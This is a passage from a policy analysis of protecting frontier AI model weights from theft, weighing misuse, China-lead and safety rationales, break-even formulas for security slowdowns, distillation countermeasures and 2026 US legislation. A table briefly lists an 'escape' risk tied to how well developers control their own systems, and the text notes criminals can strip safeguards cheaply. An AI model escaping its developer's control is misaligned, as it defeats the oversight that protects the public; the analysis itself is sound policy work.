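The Korean breaches support much of this. The banks could have required better authentication and deleted data they no longer used without an advanced American model. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together had spent about $92 million on information security in the previous year, so a lack of money does not fully explain the problem. Releasing GLM-5.3 five months later would probably have made little difference to a bank that was not using the time to fix such problems.

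Mythos Preview supports the reply that resilience needs the delay. The defenders in Project Glasswing found their 10,000 vulnerabilities while few other people had a comparable model. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, defenders and attackers would have started at the same time, and attackers would have needed only one unrepaired flaw in a target. Toner's buffer also depends on some time passing between a capability's first appearance and its spread. A theft followed by a leak would shorten that time.

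Tse and colleagues set risk limits using four factors: who might attack, what the model can do, where people use it and how resilient society is. A model that is too dangerous to release today may therefore be acceptable after hospitals, banks and software companies have improved their defences. On this approach, delay only postpones the harm unless defences improve in the meantime, and improvements that begin after attackers have the model may come too late.

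Supporters of open models also object that restrictions make defence harder. The article *When guardrails go wrong* argues that openness makes technology safer, and cites an accidental attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as a clear example of open models helping defenders. Tse and colleagues agree that defenders benefit from running a model on their own computers, where they can adapt it and do not depend on a few closed suppliers.

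This is a good argument against cutting defenders off from capable models, but it has little bearing on security against theft. A company can protect its weights and still give thousands of hospitals and banks access to the model through its own service. It can also loosen its safeguards for defenders it has vetted. The *Lawfare* article objects to mandatory guardrails and export bans, and someone could accept its whole argument and still want Anthropic to protect its weights from theft.

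Weight security and resilience compete for money and skilled people, but the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted saw value in both. They ranked deterring theft first in importance, tools that help programmers write more secure software fifth, and special hardware to protect weights eighth. That order seems sensible when open models are only a few months behind, because money spent on more secure software still helps after the next open release, while guarding a particular model no longer does much to prevent misuse by then.

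### Why biological risk may be different

Most of the recent evidence is about hacking, where the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. A model that can find a flaw can often help repair it, and a company can send the repair to millions of computers within days. Protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. A model that helps someone design a dangerous virus may also help researchers design a vaccine, but they still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Even the fastest COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop and test.

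A head start of five months can be worth having even if a defence takes 12 months to prepare, because fewer people could use the capability during those five months. The formula for software repairs leaves out this benefit, so it gives a value of zero when the defence can't be finished in time. Suppose that public access to a certain model would add 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophic biological attack. Keeping the model private for five more months would avoid about 0.4 percentage points of risk, even if nobody used the time to prepare.

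An engineered disease could also do more harm than a cyberattack. The Korean banks lost customer data, and the victims may suffer fraud, but a disease could kill people on several continents before anyone identified its source. Reducing the chance of that even slightly could justify expensive security, even if delaying the spread of an ordinary hacking tool by the same amount of time would hardly be worth the money.

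On the other hand, even with a model, a biological attacker has to obtain materials and equipment and do difficult laboratory work, whereas a hacker can do most of the job from a computer. Governments can strengthen these barriers whether or not a model has leaked, for example by requiring companies that sell custom-made DNA to check what their customers are buying.

There is less public evidence on biology than on hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was more willing than American models to answer sensitive questions, but this does not show that its answers were useful, or whether any open model could help someone make a weapon they could not otherwise have made. If a Chinese laboratory published a model that could, guarding similar American models would no longer keep that help from anyone, just as it no longer protects against GLM-5.3's hacking skills. Until then, the case for preventing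 leaks is stronger for models with dangerous biological skills than for models whose main danger is hacking, because defences against disease take longer to build.

### The four arguments under a wide and a narrow gap

The table assumes that the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model are both 12 months behind in the wide case and four months behind in the narrow case. It also assumes that the thief steals a newly released model and needs two months to get it running. If the thief steals the model three months before release, the figures in months rise by three.

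| Argument | What it depends on | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Which models anyone can download | A leak gives attackers new abilities 10 months early | A leak gives attackers new abilities 2 months early |
| Careless use | Which models the thief already has | China runs a model of this strength 10 months early | China runs a model of this strength 2 months early |
| Time for caution | How far the United States leads China | Theft removes up to 10 months | Theft removes up to 2 months |
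| Escape | How well a developer controls its own system | No effect | No effect on American systems, though more Chinese ones may pose the same danger |

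## What a narrow gap changes in security policy

Strict security slows research because researchers have to wait for permission to open files, work on machines with no internet connection and do without colleagues who fail a background check. The fifth premise of the national-lead rationale is that the protection is worth the delay. Someone who cares only about the lead can test this premise by comparing the months lost to security with the months lost to theft. When the gap is narrow, theft takes fewer months off the lead, but security delays research just as much.

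### The break-even point

Aschenbrenner's example of strict security was research at 90 percent speed. A 10 percent slowdown costs 1.2 months of progress a year. If security lowers the yearly chance of a theft by r, and a theft gives China m months, security saves r × m months a year on average. With a slowdown of s, it pays if

r × m > 12 × s

The table applies this to the four illustrative thefts used earlier, with gaps of four and eight months. The last column assumes that security lowers the yearly chance of theft by 30 percentage points, for example from 50 to 20 percent.

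| Theft | Months China gains | Cut in the yearly chance of theft needed to justify a 10 percent slowdown | Largest slowdown worth accepting for a 30-point cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, narrow gap | 2 | 60 points | 5% |
| Unreleased model, narrow gap | 5 | 24 points | 12.5% |
| Released model, wide gap | 6 | 20 points | 15% |
| Unreleased model, wide gap | 9 | 13 points | 22.5% |

In the first row, if the chance of theft starts below 60 percent a year, even perfect security that slows development this much loses more lead than it saves. Aschenbrenner's advice made more sense with the lead he expected. If a theft wiped out a two-year lead, a 10 percent slowdown would save as much lead as it lost by cutting the chance of theft by just 5 percentage points.

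The worst option is security that slows research a lot and still fails to prevent theft. Aschenbrenner doubted that companies could keep China out without something close to a government project. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 80 percent today, 60 percent with a private programme and 9 percent with a government project. A private programme that slowed research by 10 percent would be worthwhile only if a theft advanced China by more than six months. A government project could slow research by almost 12 percent and still be worthwhile for a released model with a narrow gap, or by almost 30 percent for an unreleased model.

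The formula makes security look better than it should because it ignores how a slowdown accumulates. After three years, the slowdown would have taken 3.6 months off a four-month lead, while China's gain from one stolen model ends when its own laboratories match that model. But the formula also understates the value of security in two ways. It counts one theft of one file, though an intruder may also take training methods or come back for the next model. It also assumes that China keeps its speed while America slows down. Chinese laboratories that learn from American outputs would have less to learn from, so the lead would shrink by less than 1.2 months a year.

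The break-even point stays the same if research speeds up. If AI tripled the speed of research in both countries, a month lost to security and a month lost to theft would each represent three times as much progress, so a wrong decision in either direction would do more damage.

### What high security costs

Aschenbrenner chose the 10 percent figure to make an argument and did not measure it. The true figure depends on which work the security measures slow. If a laboratory spends a quarter of its time waiting for experiments to finish, and security makes the rest of its work take 10 percent longer, the whole project takes 7.5 percent longer.

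How much security slows research also depends on how many people the rules affect. A limit on how much data can leave the servers each day would hardly hinder a researcher who never needs to move the weights. Cutting a data centre off from the internet would hinder almost everyone who works with it, including AI systems that look up documentation or install software. If a company confined the strictest rules to a tenth of its research, and the rest did not have to wait for that tenth, a 10 percent slowdown there would slow research overall by 1 percent. Security would then be worthwhile for an unreleased model with a narrow gap if it cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 2.4 percentage points. But everyone else may be waiting for the team with the newest model, in which case slowing that team would slow them too.

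The cost of good security is probably a smaller obstacle than the delay to research. In his April testimony, Lohn pointed to California's SB-53, which determines the companies it covers partly by their spending on computing and partly by annual revenue of at least $500 million. He argued that companies of that size can pay for good security without an excessive burden. It remains unclear how much security would slow their research, which may matter more to a laboratory racing its competitors.

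### Why the safety rationale gives a different answer

The break-even calculation measures every loss in months of lead. Most of the harm that worries people on safety grounds cannot be measured that way, because a leaked model can help someone attack a hospital or build a weapon whichever country is ahead.

Suppose security cuts the yearly chance of theft by 20 points and slows research by 10 percent. If a theft gives China two months, security saves 0.4 months of lead a year and costs 1.2, so someone who cares only about the lead should reject it. Now suppose that half of all stolen models leak to the public, two months before anyone could download an equivalent, and that public access to this model adds 1 percentage point a year to the chance of an attack that kills a million people. Security then prevents about 170 deaths a year on average:

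0.20 × 0.5 × (0.01 × 2/12) × 1,000,000 ≈ 167

If open models took 14 months to match the stolen one instead of two, the figure would be seven times as high. All these inputs are invented, and the figure changes in proportion to each. Still, someone can reasonably reject security if the gap is two months and accept it if the gap is 14.

On this view, slower research has a real drawback because it delays new medicines and other benefits, though people who think AI is advancing too quickly may welcome the slowdown. The length of the lead in months still matters for the argument that a lead gives American developers time for caution, so anyone who relies on that argument faces the same break-even point as someone who wants to beat China.

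### Which models to guard, and for how long

A narrow gap supports moderate protection for models already on sale. A state gains little from stealing one, so the thieves who matter most are criminals and disloyal employees, and SL3 on RAND's scale covers both. Some released models need more protection. Fable 5's weights, for example, hold the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserves for users of Mythos 5. A company should therefore choose the level of protection by what the model can do once a thief has removed its safeguards.

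Unreleased models should have at least SL4 protection, which is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state hackers. Protection has to begin during training, since a thief with enough chips could steal a partly trained model and finish training it. The case for SL5 is strongest for models that could do most of the work of AI research or help someone make a biological weapon. No company could reach SL5 when RAND assessed the problem in 2024, so a company that waits until it has such a model to start working toward SL5 will probably be too late.

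A company can relax its protection of a model's weights when stealing them would gain a thief little. If the goal is to preserve America's lead, that happens when China's best model catches up, even if its owner keeps it private. If the goal is to prevent misuse, it happens when anyone can download a model with the same dangerous skill. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at attacking browsers but not at hacking in general, so its release in August was not a good reason to stop guarding Mythos Preview altogether.

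These periods may be getting longer for hacking. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weakened the offensive abilities of their recent models. If that continues, the best downloadable hacking model could fall further behind while Chinese models stay competitive at everything else. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' biological abilities would soon be advanced enough to do harm too. Training methods need protection for longer than any single model, because a rival can use them to build the next one.

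### Measures against distillation

Much of the American response in 2026 concerned distillation. According to SC Media, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in a memo that the administration would work with American AI companies to identify Chinese efforts to extract data from American models, set up safeguards and determine possible sanctions. China's embassy called the accusations "unjustified suppression".

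Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on July 22, six days after the release of Kimi K3. He wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale, according to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Z.ai was already on it under its older name, Zhipu, and still built GLM-5.3, which suggests that a listing alone does not stop a capable laboratory.

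Congress was unusually united on the subject. Representative Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Lohn discussed the bill as a response to distillation, though its title suggests stolen weights. He thought it might be too weak to deter the practice but could help make it clearly illegal. He was unsure whether existing laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it. Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports that members of both parties proposed in October that NIST, the federal standards agency, help companies counter distillation by foreign rivals.

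Measures against distillation don't make model weights harder to steal, and if they succeed, they could make theft more tempting. By the Institute for Progress's figures, stealing a newly released model would gain a thief 4.5 months today, but 11 if distillation ended. Security that slowed development by 10 percent would then be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of theft by 11 percentage points, compared with 27 today. Officials who expect measures against distillation to work therefore have a reason to improve weight security at the same time.

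### Measures on open models and new releases

On July 24, Nvidia published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. Dozens of companies and individuals signed it. TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* lists Microsoft and Meta among them, and OpenAI and Google signed later. The signers wanted developers to be free to publish their models, partly because more people can then find and fix the flaws. OpenAI keeps the weights of its best models private, so its signature shows that a company can support open publication and still want to protect what it does not publish.

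Officials also disagreed about Chinese models. Rogin and Frankel write that Bessent and Kratsios reportedly favoured a harsher approach, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more sympathetic to keeping Chinese AI available. That dispute is about what Americans may download, so an official on either side could favour strict protection for Anthropic's servers.

Several bills deal with the use of Chinese models or the dangers of new ones:

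- The China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports.
- A bill that Congress was considering in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).
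- The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require developers to let the NSA examine powerful models before release for skills that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
- The FRONTIER Act would require developers to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside reviews, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

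The first two would not protect American weights. The American AI Security Act would work better alongside a security standard, because an NSA review could lead a company to delay releasing a dangerous model, which would give a thief more time to steal it. The FRONTIER Act could help if the plans and reviews covered theft.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2 told agencies to set up a process for defining the most powerful models and a voluntary framework under which developers could have them reviewed for security. A White House official said the framework was ready by the August deadline but gave no details.

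### The House report of November 2026

On November 20, two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, released a joint report that is the longest congressional statement on Chinese open models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees had been studying how American companies adopt Chinese models since April. They looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

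The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites the report's evidence that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, and that in August 60 percent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. He finds the report vague about specific security risks. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that the committees did not show that a Chinese model had caused an attack or a leak of sensitive data at any of the three companies.

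The report makes 12 recommendations. The main ones that Yeni Şafak and Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describe fall into these groups:

| Aim | Recommendations | Bearing on American weights |
|---|---|---|
| Build an alternative | Public support for American open-weight models | Reduces what a theft of a released model adds |
| Track and restrict Chinese models | Records of which models a product contains, and bans in federal systems, federal contracts and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure | None |
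| Share warnings | A channel for intelligence on AI threats, incident reports through CISA and an independent board to investigate serious cases | Could help laboratories notice and study a theft |
| Stop copying | Tougher action against distillation and closer examination of training-data sales to China | May make theft more attractive |
| Set common rules | Standards agreed with allies | Depends on what the standards cover |

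The proposal for American open models would give their developers public computing power and "lawful access" to frontier models for training. Uren takes this to mean a legal way to train on the outputs of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and expects those companies to lobby against it. The proposal would not require them to hand over their weights. But if it produced American open models only two months behind the frontier, a criminal who needed two months to steal a released model and get it running would end up with nothing better than the open model, which anyone could download, including Chinese laboratories.

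In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen write that Americans can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in fields such as hacking. Their example is GLM-5.3, which they compare with Mythos Preview, a model from five months earlier. That lag is barely shorter than the six months previously assumed. Their worry makes more sense if it is about safety, because a five-month lag is not reassuring when criminals can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

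### Measures that would protect weights

Lohn made the most direct proposals. He wanted the federal government to set specific, mandatory security standards for large AI developers, because the state laws in California and New York require only incident reports and security measures described in general terms. If Congress could not pass such a law, he suggested copying the directives that the Transportation Security Administration issued for pipelines and railways under both Biden and Trump. CISA, which has a similar responsibility for information technology, might be able to order AI companies to improve their security or at least report breaches.

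A mandatory standard would also deal with Aschenbrenner's tragedy of the commons, since every American company would slow down together. But CISA would need staff to enforce it, and Lohn said layoffs, uncertain leadership and government shutdowns had weakened the agency. Senate appropriators proposed more money and protection for its staff in November, according to MeriTalk.

Lohn also argued that Congress should demand assurances that AI companies can protect the technology the public is paying for before it gives them the help they want with energy, water, financing and construction permits. This would give companies a commercial reason to accept slower research. His argument that American taxpayers should not pay for a Chinese model would apply even to a company with only a small lead over China.

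It is hard to decide what counts as an assurance, because a company could meet a written standard and still lose its weights to a top-priority state operation. Lohn's proposal would be more useful if it required regular attacks by government testers rather than a certificate, though nobody can prove in advance that every attack will fail.

### Whether political support has weakened

Greenblatt wrote in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* that competitive Chinese AI made strong security "especially less politically viable". He may be right, because a politician who hears that China already has comparable models may see little point in making American companies pay to protect theirs.

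Some evidence points the other way. In May 2025, less than four months after R1's release, the House Judiciary Committee was studying ways to stop the theft of model weights (The Washington Times, 2025). Nicholas Andersen, a former cyber official in the first Trump administration, told the committee that the government might need to treat AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would let officials consider minimum security requirements.

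The clearest sign of continued support is the letters that Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, sent at the end of September 2026. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about every known attempt to gain illegal access to their weights and about their defences. He gave both rationales, warning that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a single click and that a theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity.

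Khanna wrote this more than two months after Kimi K3 came out, and he also wants the United States to lead in open models. He evidently saw no contradiction between publishing some models and guarding others. If the companies answer him, their data could also improve estimates of the chance of theft, the number that most affects the break-even calculation. He may soon have more power to press them for answers, because Democrats won the House in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

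This evidence shows that some politicians still care about theft, but it cannot show whether support for guarding weights is weaker than it would have been without R1, because both the committee's study and Khanna's letters came after R1. The attention to distillation and Chinese models in 2026 also does not prove that interest in weight security has fallen. Politicians tend to respond to problems they can see, and distillation produced public accusations with names and numbers, while no company has publicly confirmed that a state stole its frontier weights. Some work on weight security may also be secret, since the House report has a classified annex and Trump's order set up a classified process for identifying the most powerful models.
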